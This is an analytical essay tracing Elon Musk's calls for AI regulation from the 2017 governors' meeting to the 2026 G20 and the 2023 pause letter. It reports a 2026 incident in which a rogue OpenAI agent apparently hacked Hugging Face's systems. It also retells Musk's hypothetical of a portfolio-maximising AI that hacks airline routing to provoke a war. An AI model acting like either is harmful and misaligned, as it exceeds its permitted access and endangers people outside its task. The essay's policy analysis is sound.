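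Musk probably did raise AI with Obama. He had been pressing the subject on Zuckerberg, Page and many others, and he told the story before he had a trial to win. But by April 2023 he was already attacking OpenAI and starting a rival, so he had some reason to present himself as having warned people early. Musk is the only source for the hour-long warning, the request for regulation and Obama's reaction. The lack of a White House statement counts only slightly against his account, since presidents have many private conversations that their staff never describe. A briefing paper or a note of the meeting might settle the matter, but the library released these pictures in response to a request that covered only photographs and videos.

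Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, gave the meeting a large role in the origin of OpenAI. He told the jury that Musk had lobbied governments for regulation, that "the government was not stepping up", and that Musk felt he had to do something, according to *Elon Musk Testifies That He Started OpenAI to Prevent a ‘Terminator Outcome’*. Altman's first email came four days after the White House visit, which fits this account. But the lab was Altman's proposal, his email didn't mention Obama, and a month later the two men still planned to publish their letter. One conversation with a president was also weak evidence that the government would not act, particularly as Musk has never said which kind of regulation he asked Obama for.

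## The 2017 speech to US governors: regulation before harm

On Saturday, July 15, 2017, Musk publicly called for AI regulation, which he says he had already asked Obama for in private, and this time he gave his reasons. He was speaking to more than 30 state governors at a meeting of the National Governors Association in Providence, Rhode Island. Brian Sandoval, the Republican governor of Nevada, interviewed him for about an hour. The two men knew each other well because Nevada had given Tesla a $1.3 billion package of incentives to build a battery factory there. AI took up only a small part of the hour, according to *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’* (Morris, 2017), published the same day. It came up because Sandoval asked whether robots were going to take everybody's jobs.

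Musk replied that he kept "sounding the alarm bell", but that until people saw robots going down the street killing people, they would not know how to react. Singju Post's *The Future The World & Technology* has a transcript of the whole session. His case for proactive regulation, put in order, runs like this:

1. AI endangers civilisation as a whole. Car accidents, plane crashes, faulty drugs and bad food hurt some of the people in a society, but the society carries on.
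2. Governments normally regulate an industry only after years of harm and public outcry, with the companies resisting. With AI, that would be too late.
3. AI companies cannot slow down alone, because a competitor that kept going would crush them.
4. Regulators therefore have to act before the harm, and have to hold back all the companies at once.

The conclusion also depends on whether officials can write useful rules for a technology that nobody has built yet, a question Musk barely discussed.

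### The danger to society as a whole

Musk supported the first premise with a hypothetical story, which he told when John Hickenlooper, the Democratic governor of Colorado, asked what leaders should do about such a large risk. An AI whose only goal was to increase the value of a share portfolio could buy defence companies, bet against consumer companies, and then start a war by hacking into an airline's routing server, sending a passenger jet over a war zone, and anonymously tipping off one side that an enemy aircraft was overhead. Musk was thinking of the Malaysia Airlines jet shot down over Ukraine in 2014, but he stressed that he did not believe an AI had been responsible.

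Yann LeCun of Facebook thought people who feared a robot takeover were projecting human traits onto machines. In NPR's *Musk's Warning Sparks Call For Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, he said that the desire to dominate others goes with testosterone rather than intelligence, and that testosterone is something "which AI systems won't have". Fei-Fei Li, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, told Scharping (2017) in *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors* that machines have no values except human ones.

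Both may be right without refuting the portfolio story, because the AI in it only pursues the goal that people gave it. LeCun's objection works against Musk's own example of robots in the street, but not against what Musk called the most dangerous case, a "deep intelligence in the network".

Musk's story showed how an AI could harm people who had never bought or used it, which is already a good reason for regulation. But it did not show how AI could end civilisation, because a war is not an existential risk unless it becomes something like a full nuclear exchange. He also did not separate this danger from unemployment. He called AI "the scariest problem" just after saying that robots would do everything better than people, and the transcript doesn't make clear whether he meant the lost jobs or AI in general. Mass unemployment would come gradually and visibly, so governments could respond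 to it in the usual way.

Other researchers told Scharping that the danger was too distant to deserve attention:

- Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, had surveyed 300 leading researchers, and most expected machines as smart as humans to take at least 50 more years. He thought that safety researchers would have worked out the necessary safeguards by then.
- Martin Ford, who had written a book about robots and unemployment, put Musk's danger at least 30 to 50 years away.
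- Oren Etzioni called Musk's concern a distraction from jobs and weapons, and wrote that AI needs regulation "like the Pacific ocean needs global warming".

The 50-year forecast looks poor in hindsight, since GPT-4 came out less than six years after the speech, and Walsh's confidence about safeguards depended on having decades to develop them. Musk wisely gave the governors no date for the danger, but his prediction that almost all new cars would be autonomous within ten years also looks poor in hindsight.

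The complaint about distraction is weak because governments can address distant and present dangers at the same time, as Walsh showed. He called Musk alarmist but also wanted governments to start regulating AI immediately, because of biased algorithms, autonomous weapons, lost privacy and distorted political debate. An agency that studied the AI industry could look into all of these problems.

### Acting before the harm

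The historical part of Musk's second premise, that regulation tends to follow harm, is roughly right. In 1958 Congress created the agency that became the FAA, two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people. His prediction that waiting would be fatal in the case of AI is harder to support.

Governments may be able to regulate AI in response to harm, contrary to Musk's claim that this would be too late, because smaller accidents may come before a catastrophic one. One such accident seems to have happened in 2026, when a rogue OpenAI agent, a program that acts with little human supervision, set off a hack that compromised the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Insurance Journal's *US Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation at G20 Tech Meeting* (2026) listed the hack among the events that had raised concern about how closely companies watch their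 tests. People could learn from it without anyone dying. Breaking into somebody else's computers is also the first step in Musk's story about an AI told to maximize the value of a stock portfolio.

One reply to this on Musk's behalf is that governments are slow, and a warning is useful only if somebody acts on it in time. He had told the governors that it normally takes many years to set up an agency after things start going wrong. Another reply is that reactive regulation depends on people seeing what caused the harm. Musk did not make this point, but his example supports it. In the portfolio story, the public would blame the soldiers who shot down the plane, and nobody would know that an AI had sent it there.

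Hickenlooper gave NPR a third reason for acting early. Once an industry is established, he said, everyone in it has an interest to defend, and regulating it means taking something away from someone. This argument is more modest than Musk's and easier to accept, because it holds even if AI poses no existential threat.

Doug Ducey, the Republican governor of Arizona, was not persuaded. He had spent much of his time in office cutting regulations, and was surprised that Musk wanted them "before we know exactly what we're dealing with". He repeated an example he had heard, in which somebody invents a colourless, odourless, tasteless, explosive gas, people say it has to be banned, and the world ends up without natural gas. He still did not understand what kind of regulation Musk wanted, "beyond slow down".

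The history of natural gas supports both men's arguments. A ban would have been a costly mistake, as Ducey said. But in 1937 odourless gas leaked beneath a school in New London, Texas, and exploded, killing about 300 people, most of them children. Texas then required suppliers to add a smell to the gas. The rule was inexpensive, and officials could have written it before the explosion, since everyone in the business knew the gas had no smell. Early regulation can therefore save lives without stopping a technology, but only when somebody understands the specific danger well enough to know what to require. In 2017 nobody could have named a comparable requirement for advanced AI.

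Musk had given an even better example for Ducey earlier in the session. When cars were new and frightening, he said, many states required somebody to walk a hundred paces ahead of them with a lantern. He was joking about rules that outlive their purpose, since regulations are "immortal" unless someone repeals them. But the lantern rule was also proactive regulation, which lawmakers had written out of fear before they knew what cars would do. Musk's general remedy was to review old rules regularly, and he called AI "a rare case" in which acting first was worth the drawbacks. That is a fair position if the danger is as large as he thinks, because extinction, unlike a bad rule, can't be reversed.

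### The race between companies

The third premise is that competition can override good intentions. Musk said that if your competitor is racing to build AI and you are not, "they will crush you", and shareholders will ask why you are developing it more slowly. The head of a company could therefore agree with Musk about the danger and still feel unable to stop.

Suppose companies A and B are each about to train a powerful model, and each can either stop for safety checks or race ahead. The numbers here are invented. The market will yield $10 billion in profit, which the companies split equally if they make the same choice. If only one races, it gets $9 billion and the other gets $1 billion. Racing also makes an accident more likely, and each company that races costs A and B $2 billion each on average. The table shows what each company ends up with, in billions of dollars.

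| | B checks | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A checks** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A loses 1, B gets 7 |
| **A races** | A gets 7, B loses 1 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A does better by racing whether B checks (7 instead of 5) or races (1 instead of -1). B is in the same position, so both race and get 1 each, although each would have got 5 if both had checked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The table leaves out the public, which would bear most of the damage from an accident and has no say in either company's choice.

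If a regulator fines any company that skips the checks more than $2 billion, checking becomes the better choice whatever the other company does, and both companies end up richer than they would without the rule. But the fine has to apply to both. If the regulator can only reach A, then A checks and loses money while B races, and the accident risk remains. This is why Musk wanted regulators to act "for all the teams in the game".

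The outcome changes if an accident would cost each company more than the extra profit from racing. Suppose that it costs them $6 billion each, and that one reckless company is enough to cause it. If B checks, A now gets $5 billion by checking and only $3 billion by racing, so it prefers to check. If B races, A loses $5 billion by checking and $1 billion by racing, so it races too. Each company would be careful if it could be sure that the other was. Instead of fining anyone, a regulator might only need an inspector who could reliably tell each company what the other was doing.

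The first table probably better describes how real AI companies have behaved, because a company cannot lose more than it owns, however many people it hurts. But the second case fits Altman's 2015 plan for a lab quite well, since he assumed that others would race.

Some of Musk's critics agreed with him about the race between companies to develop AI. Walsh told Scharping that the technology giants were investing billions in a "winner takes all contest" and that there were serious questions about letting them regulate themselves. Raja Chatila, who chaired an ethics initiative at the engineering association IEEE, thought the greater immediate risk was that companies put growth and shareholder value above the welfare of society.

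Ford used the race to argue for the opposite conclusion, saying that the United States was competing with China and must not fall behind. In terms of the table, B is now a Chinese company that an American regulator cannot fine. Musk responded to a similar objection, that regulation would drive AI companies to China, by asking, "Has Boeing moved to China?" He said that companies do not leave a country over regulation unless it is really overbearing. That is a good answer about American companies leaving, but it does not address Chinese companies that were never in America. For those, his argument requires an international agreement. He had mentioned international oversight at MIT in 2014, but he did not propose any to the governors.

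### The agency and the comparison with aviation

When Hickenlooper and Ducey pressed him for details, Musk described an agency that would first gain insight into what AI companies were doing, because "right now the government does not even have insight". It would then make rules to protect the public. He repeated this sequence in his calls for an agency over the next few years.

The sequence reasonably answers Ducey's complaint about regulating the unknown, since the agency's first job is to learn about it. It leaves Ducey's other question open, because Musk never said what the rules might be. Musk also seemed sure of what the agency would find. Once the government was aware, he said, people would be "extremely afraid, as they should be". But a real inquiry might find that Etzioni was right, that the danger was remote and that few or no rules were needed. People who disagree about the danger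 could therefore agree to start with an inquiry, though Etzioni rejected even that. He preferred public education and research into "AI guardians", AI systems that would monitor other AI systems.

Reporters disagreed slightly about what kind of agency Musk meant. In the Wall Street Journal report *Arizona Governor Doug Ducey questions Musk over creation of new rules statement*, Higgins described a body to guide the technology's development. GeekWire wrote that the federal government should set it up and suggested its own name for it, the "Federal Artificial Intelligence Administration". Musk did not specify the level of government, but the regulators he named as models were all federal. A single state would have had trouble holding back "all the teams", and the governors he was addressing could not carry out his proposal.

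He was much less consistent about what the agency could do. He told Ducey that he was "just talking about making sure that there is awareness at the government level", which describes gathering information, the lightest kind of regulation. About half an hour earlier, he had told Sandoval that regulators should make companies pause, and that a company could go ahead when "the regulators are convinced that it's safe to proceed". That would require approval in advance, one of the heaviest kinds of regulation. e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor's Interview*, a separate transcript of the main passage on AI, has almost the same words, so this was not a transcription error. Ducey's "slow down" was a fair summary of what he had heard.

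Musk's comparison with aviation supports the heavier version. He pointed out that regulators already oversaw his own companies, including the FAA at SpaceX, and admitted that this could be irksome. But he said that if people were asked whether to abolish the FAA and trust aircraft manufacturers not to cut corners in a quarter when profits were down, they would say "Hell no". He thought even extreme libertarians would want someone to oversee the aircraft companies.

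The FAA example is good evidence that people come to value strict safety regulation and that an industry can prosper under it, but poor evidence that governments can regulate before harm occurs. The FAA exists because of accidents, and it learned much of what it knows about safe aircraft from investigations of later ones. An AI agency acting before any disaster would have none to learn from, and Musk's first premise implies that it could not safely wait for one. It would have to rely on tests, near misses and theory, which is possible but makes it more likely that its rules would be too strict or too lax.

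### Zuckerberg and the cost of caution

Mark Zuckerberg had tried to change Musk's mind over dinner in 2014. In July 2017 he attacked Musk's views publicly in a live video, calling them "pretty irresponsible" and saying he did not understand people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios". Metz summarises Zuckerberg's argument as a warning that panic about AI, so early in its development, could threaten the benefits of technologies like self-driving cars and AI in health care. On 25 July Musk replied on Twitter that he had talked to Zuckerberg about this and that "his understanding of the subject is limited".

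The tweet got a lot of attention but contained no argument. Zuckerberg had a serious point that delay also causes deaths. If self-driving cars turn out to be safer than human drivers, people will die because of a rule that holds the cars back for five years. Musk accepted this reasoning for Tesla. Metz writes that on an earnings call the following year, Musk criticised the news media for not focusing on the deaths that autonomous driving could prevent. But the point is much stronger against rules for cars than against rules for the kind of AI Musk feared, and regulators can write rules for one without the other.

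Musk gave a better reply on 2 August 2017, during another Tesla earnings call. *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence* (Korosec, 2017) printed his remarks in full. He said any risk to the public "deserves at least insight from the government", which he distinguished from oversight. He thought governments should understand what was happening before deciding which rules were appropriate. He said he was not asking anyone to stop developing AI, which he thought had great benefits, and complained that people had written "straw man, hyperbole things" about his position.

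Some of them probably had. But he had told the governors that regulators should make companies pause until the regulators were convinced it was safe, so readers had reason to think he wanted to stop some AI development. The August version is easier to defend but would do less. An agency with insight but no other powers could not make a reckless company slow down, though it could help careful companies trust one another, as in the second version of the example above.

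Hassabis, who thought Musk's views extreme, told Metz in 2018 that Zuckerberg's were extreme too.

### What the governors did

Hickenlooper was the most interested. He told NPR a few days later that he had spent more time thinking about Musk's warning than about anything else he had heard that weekend. He said that the room had been silent and that many governors felt they were in the presence of an Alexander Graham Bell or a Thomas Edison. He suggested that a group of Republican and Democratic governors work together on possible solutions.

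There is no sign that they did, or that any state created an AI agency because of the speech. Musk's appearance had opened Sandoval's year-long programme on innovation. The National Governors Association's *NGA Summer Meeting Highlights Innovation, International Collaboration* described the programme as concentrating on energy and transport, and its *Transportation Innovation Summit* shows that the summit in Nevada the following January was about transport. In 2025, for *Elon Musk's first foray into high-level politics looked very different*, NBC News contacted nearly 20 of the governors who had been in Providence. Only Terry McAuliffe of Virginia remembered the speech in any detail. He said Musk had been "very, very dark" about AI and had scared many of the governors. Dennis Daugaard of South Dakota remembered that Musk was worried about AI, but had forgotten asking him a question.

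States took up AI regulation years later, mostly for reasons closer to Walsh's than to Musk's. Colorado's measure aimed to protect people from discrimination when AI systems help decide who gets a job, a home or health care. By 2026 xAI was suing to stop it, according to the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group. In Providence Musk had said that most AI companies, "not mine", would squawk about regulation. The lawsuit casts some doubt on that exception, though it does not contradict his argument for regulation, which concerned a threat to civilisation rather than discrimination.

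The Associated Press reported that before the session that weekend, Musk had also asked some of the governors to lift laws that protect independent dealers by stopping carmakers from selling directly to customers. These laws kept Tesla from opening its own shops. Tesla had requested a meeting with John Bel Edwards of Louisiana, who had recently signed such a law. Edwards told Musk to come and work out a compromise with the state's car dealers. The subject also came up in private meetings with the governors of Rhode Island and Connecticut, but Musk did not mention it on stage.

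Musk could consistently want stricter rules for AI and looser ones for car sales, because dealership laws do much more for dealers' incomes than for anybody's safety, which makes them a fair example of regulatory capture. The difference in how he pursued the two is more telling. On car sales, he privately asked particular governors for a change that their states had the power to make. On AI, he answered questions from the stage, and there is no report that he followed up with any of the governors, including Hickenlooper.

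### "Default legal": the G20 meeting of September 2026

Nine years later, on 1 September 2026, Musk spoke by video to G20 ministers meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, asked him what foreign governments should and should not do. Axios' *EU tech chief* (2026) quotes his answer most fully. Musk wanted an environment "relatively free of regulation", in which "new things must be default legal as opposed to default illegal". He said that things are generally illegal by default in the European Union, and that this slows new technology.

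His hosts wanted much the same. Kratsios was promoting "Carolina Principles", under which countries would reserve new regulation for "novel considerations", and a White House official said the United States would press other members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI (Geo News, *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting*, 2026), whereas Musk had asked for such a body in 2017.

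정 (2026), a Korean report titled *머스크·저커버그, G20에 "AI 규제 풀고 데이터센터 늘려야*, paraphrases Musk as arguing that governments should allow new technology in principle and regulate it when problems arise. He had told the governors in 2017 that this kind of reactive regulation would come too late. But the part about regulating when problems arise may be the reporter's reading of "default legal", since it is not in the words Axios quotes.

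Musk also warned the governors in 2017 that rules can hold back innovation, and compared young companies to saplings that need more protection than a giant redwood. He used the same image at the G20 in 2026, according to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект і робототехніка* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the talk. In 2017, however, he treated AI as an exception to his general dislike of regulation. He made no such exception in the 2026 answer that Axios quotes, which he gave at a meeting about AI policy.

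The two positions are compatible under the mild version of the 2017 proposal, which would require companies to tell an agency what they are training but leave them free to train it. New things would still be legal by default. The stronger version, under which companies may proceed only once regulators are convinced that it is safe, would make a new AI model illegal until somebody approves it, which is what Musk now criticised the EU for. On that point he had either changed his mind or was keeping quiet about an important exception.

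If Musk did not call for regulation at the meeting, his silence would be hard to explain. Hassabis, who also spoke there, called on the ministers to set up safety tests for AI systems, so the hosts' preferences did not prevent a speaker from asking for some regulation. Zuckerberg argued against restricting open-weight models, whose core parts anyone can download, which put him on the same side as Musk after their earlier disagreement. Musk also did not think that progress had slowed. InternetUA reports that he expected AI to be capable, within 12 to 18 months, of almost any task that does not involve handling physical objects. In 2017, when his critics thought such machines were half a century away, he had already wanted regulators to start on AI "pronto".

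## Calls for an oversight agency, 2018 to 2022

For five years after the governors' meeting, Musk kept asking for a public body to oversee AI, mostly in interviews and on Twitter, to audiences with no power to create one. He proposed different roles for it at different times. The table covers the six most informative occasions. Joe Rogan and Lex Fridman host podcasts, and Recode was a technology news site.

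| Occasion | Body | What it would do | National or international | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South by Southwest, March 2018 | Public body | Confirm that everyone is developing AI safely | Not stated | Insight, then oversight |
| Rogan, September 2018 | Government committee | Make or propose rules | National, by implication | Insight, then rules |
| Recode, November 2018 | Government committee | Write rules in consultation with industry | National, by implication | A year or two of insight, then rules |
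| Fridman, November 2019 | Government agency | Confirm that AI is not a public safety risk | National, by implication | Not stated |
| Twitter, February 2020 | None named | Regulate every organisation developing advanced AI | Both | Not stated |
| Rogan, probably February 2021 | Agency like the FAA or the Food and Drug Administration | Tell companies yes or no, "or at least" report to the public | National, by implication | Not stated |

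### The nuclear comparison

On 11 March 2018, Jonathan Nolan, co-creator of the television series *Westworld*, interviewed Musk at South by Southwest, a technology, film and music festival in Austin, Texas. The festival's own account, *Our Last Innovation?* (Preliasco, 2018), quotes Musk calling for "a public body that has insight and then oversight". The International Business Times version omits "then", which loses the order of the two steps. The festival's wording is probably right, since it matches what Musk said before and afterwards.

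He also said that AI was far more dangerous than nuclear warheads, and that nobody would suggest letting just anyone build those. He called the absence of oversight "insane", Global News reported the next day in *Elon Musk calls lack of A.I. oversight ‘insane’* (2018).

Governments forbid private nuclear warheads, so the comparison supports something much stricter than the body Musk described, which would study AI companies for a while and then write rules for them. The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that civilian nuclear material is not going into weapons, would be a better nuclear model for his proposal. But those inspectors can measure uranium, and in 2018 there was no agreement on what an AI inspector should measure.

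At the festival, Musk also said that experts who thought AI was not progressing had a weak "batting average", and gave the game of Go as his example. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero had learned Go by playing against itself and, by Preliasco's account, had become superhuman in about 70 hours. A Go program is no threat to anyone, but the example does help the case for insight, because officials have a good reason to look inside the companies if outside experts keep misjudging the speed of progress.

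### The government committee

Musk described the committee most fully in the autumn of 2018. He told Joe Rogan on 7 September that it was "an obvious thing to do", according to the transcript on The Singju Post. He said that once its members had learned about the subject, they could "make maybe some rules or propose some rules". A committee that could only propose rules would need Congress or an agency to adopt them.

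In November he gave Recode's Kara Swisher a timetable, in a passage that NowComment reproduces. The committee would spend "a year or two gaining insight about AI", and then work with industry on rules that gave "the highest probability for a safe advent of AI". When Swisher asked whether he saw that happening, he said, "I do not."

A committee that started then would have finished its study by the end of 2020, about two years before ChatGPT. That timing looks good in hindsight, but it was slow given Musk's 2014 forecast of serious danger within five years, or ten at most.

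Rogan disliked the idea of leaving AI to the government. He wanted Musk to handle it, or the companies to agree among themselves, as they might agree not to dump toxic waste in the ocean. Musk answered that he did not have the power to regulate other companies. Rogan's example also weakens his argument, because laws are much of what keeps toxic waste out of the ocean.

### "This was futile"

When Rogan asked whether AI was one of his main worries, Musk said it was, but less than it used to be, "mostly due to taking more of a fatalistic attitude". He said he had tried for years to convince people to slow AI down and regulate it, but "This was futile." TimesLIVE's *Don't blame the dagga* (2018) quoted the same words four days later.

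Musk slightly exaggerated his list of attempts. He said he had met Obama and Congress, and had been "at a meeting of all 50 governors", where he talked about "just AI danger". Far fewer than 50 governors attended the Providence meeting, most of the session was about other things, and at least one governor, Hickenlooper, had listened. In 2015 Musk had also agreed to hold back the letter on regulation.

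Musk's warnings had produced no regulation, but he had not tried very hard by the standards of ordinary lobbying, which usually involves a draft bill and a legislator willing to sponsor it. A serious campaign might well have failed anyway, because many researchers thought the danger was decades off. Musk told Rogan that officials didn't quite understand the problem, didn't think it was near, or were "not sure what to do about it". He could have helped with the last of these by proposing specific rules.

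It is also hard to see what the committee's rules would achieve if AI is "definitely going to be outside of human control", as he told Rogan. One answer is that he expected the most likely danger, at least on the way to "serious AI", to be people using it as a weapon against each other, which governments can do something about. In the long term, he preferred that humans merge with AI through Neuralink's implants, which he could work on without waiting for an AI agency.

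Few people took any of this as a policy proposal. Musk smoked marijuana towards the end of the two-and-a-half-hour interview, and almost all the headlines were about that, as Indie Auto's *Elon Musk's infamous interview* (2018) complained. In 2014, his remark that developing AI was "summoning the demon" had similarly drawn attention away from his call for oversight.

### Seat belts

Musk's favourite example of slow regulation in these years was seat belts. He told Rogan that carmakers had successfully fought seat-belt rules for "more than a decade", even though the numbers were "extremely obvious", and that many people died before regulators required seat belts. With AI, he said, "You can't take 10 years from the point at which it's dangerous."

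The delay he claimed is about right. Ford offered belts as an option on its 1956 models, and Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959. Congress passed a law providing for federal car safety standards in 1966, and belts became mandatory in new American cars in 1968, about twelve years after Ford's option. Global Government Forum's *Elon Musk urges governments to protect public from AI* (2019) also gives 1968 as the date. In his later interview with Rogan, Musk said the fight took "ten to twenty years", which is too long unless it includes the industry's later resistance to airbags.

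He told Fridman that "hundreds of thousands of people probably died" because of the delay, which is almost certainly too high. About half a million people died on American roads in those twelve years, many of them pedestrians. Seat belts cut the risk of death for people in the front seats by a little under half, and only when worn. Most Americans did not wear them until states began requiring it in 1984.

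The example is a good argument against waiting, even with a smaller death toll. If an industry could delay a cheap, proven device for twelve years, AI companies could presumably delay rules for longer, because the evidence of danger is disputed and there is no proven device to require.

But the seat belt example is a poor argument for a committee that starts by studying the problem. By Musk's account, the facts about seat belts were clear from the beginning, so another year or two of study would only have added to the delay. The government lacked the power to overrule the carmakers until Congress granted it in 1966. Musk's committee would have written its rules "in consultation with industry", which is normal and often useful, but he had just described how hard an industry can fight a rule it dislikes.

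### From committee to referee

By November 2019 Musk had dropped the idea of a committee and wanted an agency. According to a transcript, Fridman asked him to choose among research on AI safety, settling other planets and merging with AI. Musk said that safety lacked investment, then turned immediately to regulation. He wanted a government agency "that oversees anything related to AI", and compared it to the Food and Drug Administration, NHTSA and the FAA. He called such a body a "government referee", and used the word "referee" again at the Senate four years later.

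Only some of those agencies require permission before a product goes on sale, so it is unclear from the comparison whether an AI company would need it. "Anything related to AI" was also far too broad, since it would cover spam filters and film recommendations.

In the later Rogan interview, quoted at length in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Elon Musk Talks Auto Safety and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Musk came closest to specifying what powers an oversight agency should have. He said somebody has to tell Facebook, Google or Tesla whether what they are doing is acceptable, or "at least report back to the public". The first role is approval and the second is outside testing. The word "referee" fits approval better, because a referee on a sports field can stop play.

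Musk also explained why the regulator should be a government agency. When Rogan doubted that an agency could do the job, Musk replied that regulatory capture was possible with a government agency but more likely with an industry body. He said there would still be "some significant risk" with an agency, but that the good outweighed the bad.

In the same conversation, Musk unintentionally showed why companies need a regulator to test their products instead of relying on their own confidence in them. He said that advanced airbags might have made seat belts unnecessary, and that an unbelted child sitting in a bad position in a Tesla was "probably still fine". Tesla does adjust its airbags to the passenger's size and position, but engineers design airbags to work with seat belts. In the 1990s, airbags killed dozens of children who were unbelted or sitting too close.

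### "Including Tesla"

On 17 February 2020, Musk responded on Twitter to a critical MIT Technology Review article about OpenAI, writing that OpenAI should be more open. He then wrote, "All orgs developing advanced AI should be regulated, including Tesla". Asked whether individual governments or global organisations such as the United Nations should do this, he replied, "Both". The Next Web reported the exchange the next day, and Digital Trends reproduces the posts. Musk could have cited them in 2026, when OpenAI's lawyer asked whether he had ever posted about AI regulation.

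By answering "both," Musk returned to the "national and international level" he had mentioned at MIT. He did not say how the two levels would share the work. One possible model is aviation, where a United Nations agency sets common standards and national authorities such as the FAA enforce them. This approach would also begin to address the problem of Chinese companies, which he had left unresolved in Providence.

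Futurism was sceptical of the post about Tesla, and pointed out that industries often argue for their own regulation for tactical reasons. The warning is fair, but the post offers little evidence of such a motive, because Musk named no rule that would have favoured Tesla. Naming Tesla also conceded little, since NHTSA already had authority over its cars and "advanced AI" might not have included driving software. The post does show that he wanted a rule for everyone, which his argument about competition requires.

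### Congress, and a quieter Musk

No legislator seems to have taken up Musk's proposal in the form he made it, though Congress was working on similar ideas. In December 2017 Senator Maria Cantwell, Representative John Delaney and others introduced a bill to create an advisory committee on AI in the Commerce Department, but it did not pass. In August 2018, a few weeks before Musk told Rogan that nobody had listened, Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The commission, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, delivered its final report in March 2021.

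The commission spent more than two years studying AI, but it focused mainly on how the United States could stay ahead of China and use AI in defence, and it could not make rules for companies. Musk was therefore right that the committee he had proposed did not exist, though it was an overstatement to say that nobody in Washington was studying AI. There is no sign that he campaigned for the bill or the commission.

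The European Union went further in April 2021, when the European Commission proposed the AI Act, which would require checks on some high-risk systems before they went on sale. The proposal mainly addressed product safety and people's rights, and had very little to do with existential risk.

Musk kept calling for AI oversight, but his requests became shorter and vaguer. In December 2020 he told Mathias Döpfner, the head of the publisher Axel Springer, that it was important to have "some kind of government oversight", according to *Elon Musk makes clear his stance on self-driving cars* (Choi, 2020). This was hardly more specific than what he had said at MIT six years earlier.

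Musk said he cared less because he had become fatalistic, which is plausible, since people tend to give up on causes that make no progress. He was also very busy, and Tesla was in serious trouble in 2018. A less flattering possible explanation is that he had more to lose from an AI agency as Tesla's driving software advanced. The company released a test version of what it calls "full self-driving" in October 2020. But he had asked that same year for Tesla to be regulated, so there is little evidence for this explanation.

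### After ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Three days later Musk wrote on Twitter, which he now owned, "ChatGPT is scary good. We are not far from dangerously strong AI" (Fortune, 2022). That month he also called AI's lack of regulatory oversight a major problem and wrote that he had been calling for safety regulation for over a decade. His first known public call for regulation was at MIT, eight years earlier.

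Musk was right about the lack of oversight, at least in the United States. In October the White House had published a nonbinding *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, but no federal law had required OpenAI to show ChatGPT to anyone or notify the government before releasing it.

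## The March 2023 open letter for a pause, and the founding of xAI

Less than four months after ChatGPT came out, Musk signed an open letter calling for a severe form of AI regulation, a pause. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. Musk had registered his own AI company on 9 March, but this was not yet public.

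The letter was written by the institute Musk had supported in 2015, not by Musk himself. The physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn had helped to found the institute. Fortune (2023) reported on 29 March that more than 1,100 people had signed, including Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most influential researchers in AI, also signed, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, an announcement from Mila, the research institute he founded. The number of signatures has since passed 31,000.

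### The terms of the letter

The signatories wanted the companies to pause voluntarily. The pause had to be "public and verifiable" and include "all key actors". If the companies could not arrange one quickly, the signatories wanted governments to "institute a moratorium".

The letter proposed that labs and independent experts use the pause to write shared safety protocols, and that outside experts audit how the labs applied them. Systems built under the protocols would have to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". That is the standard of proof for a criminal conviction, and it is much stricter than the precedent cited in the letter's footnote, an international principle that AI systems should not pose "unreasonable safety risk".

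The proposed pause would have allowed work on AI systems no more powerful than GPT-4 to continue. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (31 March 2023), the Future of Life Institute explained that it did not want to ban AI research in general or products already on the market, and that the pause concerned a very small number of companies.

The signatories also asked developers and policymakers to speed up work on permanent rules, which should include at least:

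- new regulatory authorities dedicated to AI
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- watermarks and similar systems, to distinguish real material from synthetic and to trace leaked models
- public funding for technical research on AI safety
- institutions to cope with economic and political disruption, especially to democracy

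This covers most of the range from information-gathering to liability. It may also include licensing, because the institute did not say whether a company could release a model without a certificate.

Musk had never publicly backed such a detailed list of proposals. He had usually argued that a public body should study AI companies before regulating them, but the letter called for a pause in training before any such study had taken place. In 2017 he had denied wanting to stop AI development, but he now wanted to stop part of it.

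### How to check a pause, and how it could fail

The letter contained no method for verifying the pause. "More powerful than GPT-4" is also a hard rule to apply, because nobody knows exactly how capable a model will be until it has been trained. An inspector needs something to measure beforehand, and the best candidate is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. An inspector can estimate this number by multiplying the number of chips by the speed of each chip, the share of that speed they reach in practice, and the length of the training in seconds.

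OpenAI kept secret how many operations it used to train GPT-4, but the research group Epoch AI has estimated the number at about 2 × 10^25. Each of Nvidia's A100 chips can perform about 3.1 × 10^14 operations a second, and a reasonable guess is that a company would get 40 percent of that in practice. A company with 10,000 A100s could then perform about 1.25 × 10^18 operations a second, and would need 16 million seconds, or about six months, to match GPT-4's training. The same number of Nvidia's H100 chips, which are roughly three times as fast, would need about two months.

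An inspector who knew how many chips a company had could work out how soon it could break the pause. But companies use the same chips to serve their customers, and from outside, a data centre running ChatGPT looks much like one training its successor. To tell the two apart, somebody would have to see the company's records or work inside it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, proposed a way of doing this. He wants each frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators much the same access as its employees, as bank supervisors sometimes have, so that they can examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished product. No lab had such a team in March 2023, and no government was tracking large pools of computing power. The institute listed tracking among the things to develop, so the pause depended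 on tools that did not yet exist.

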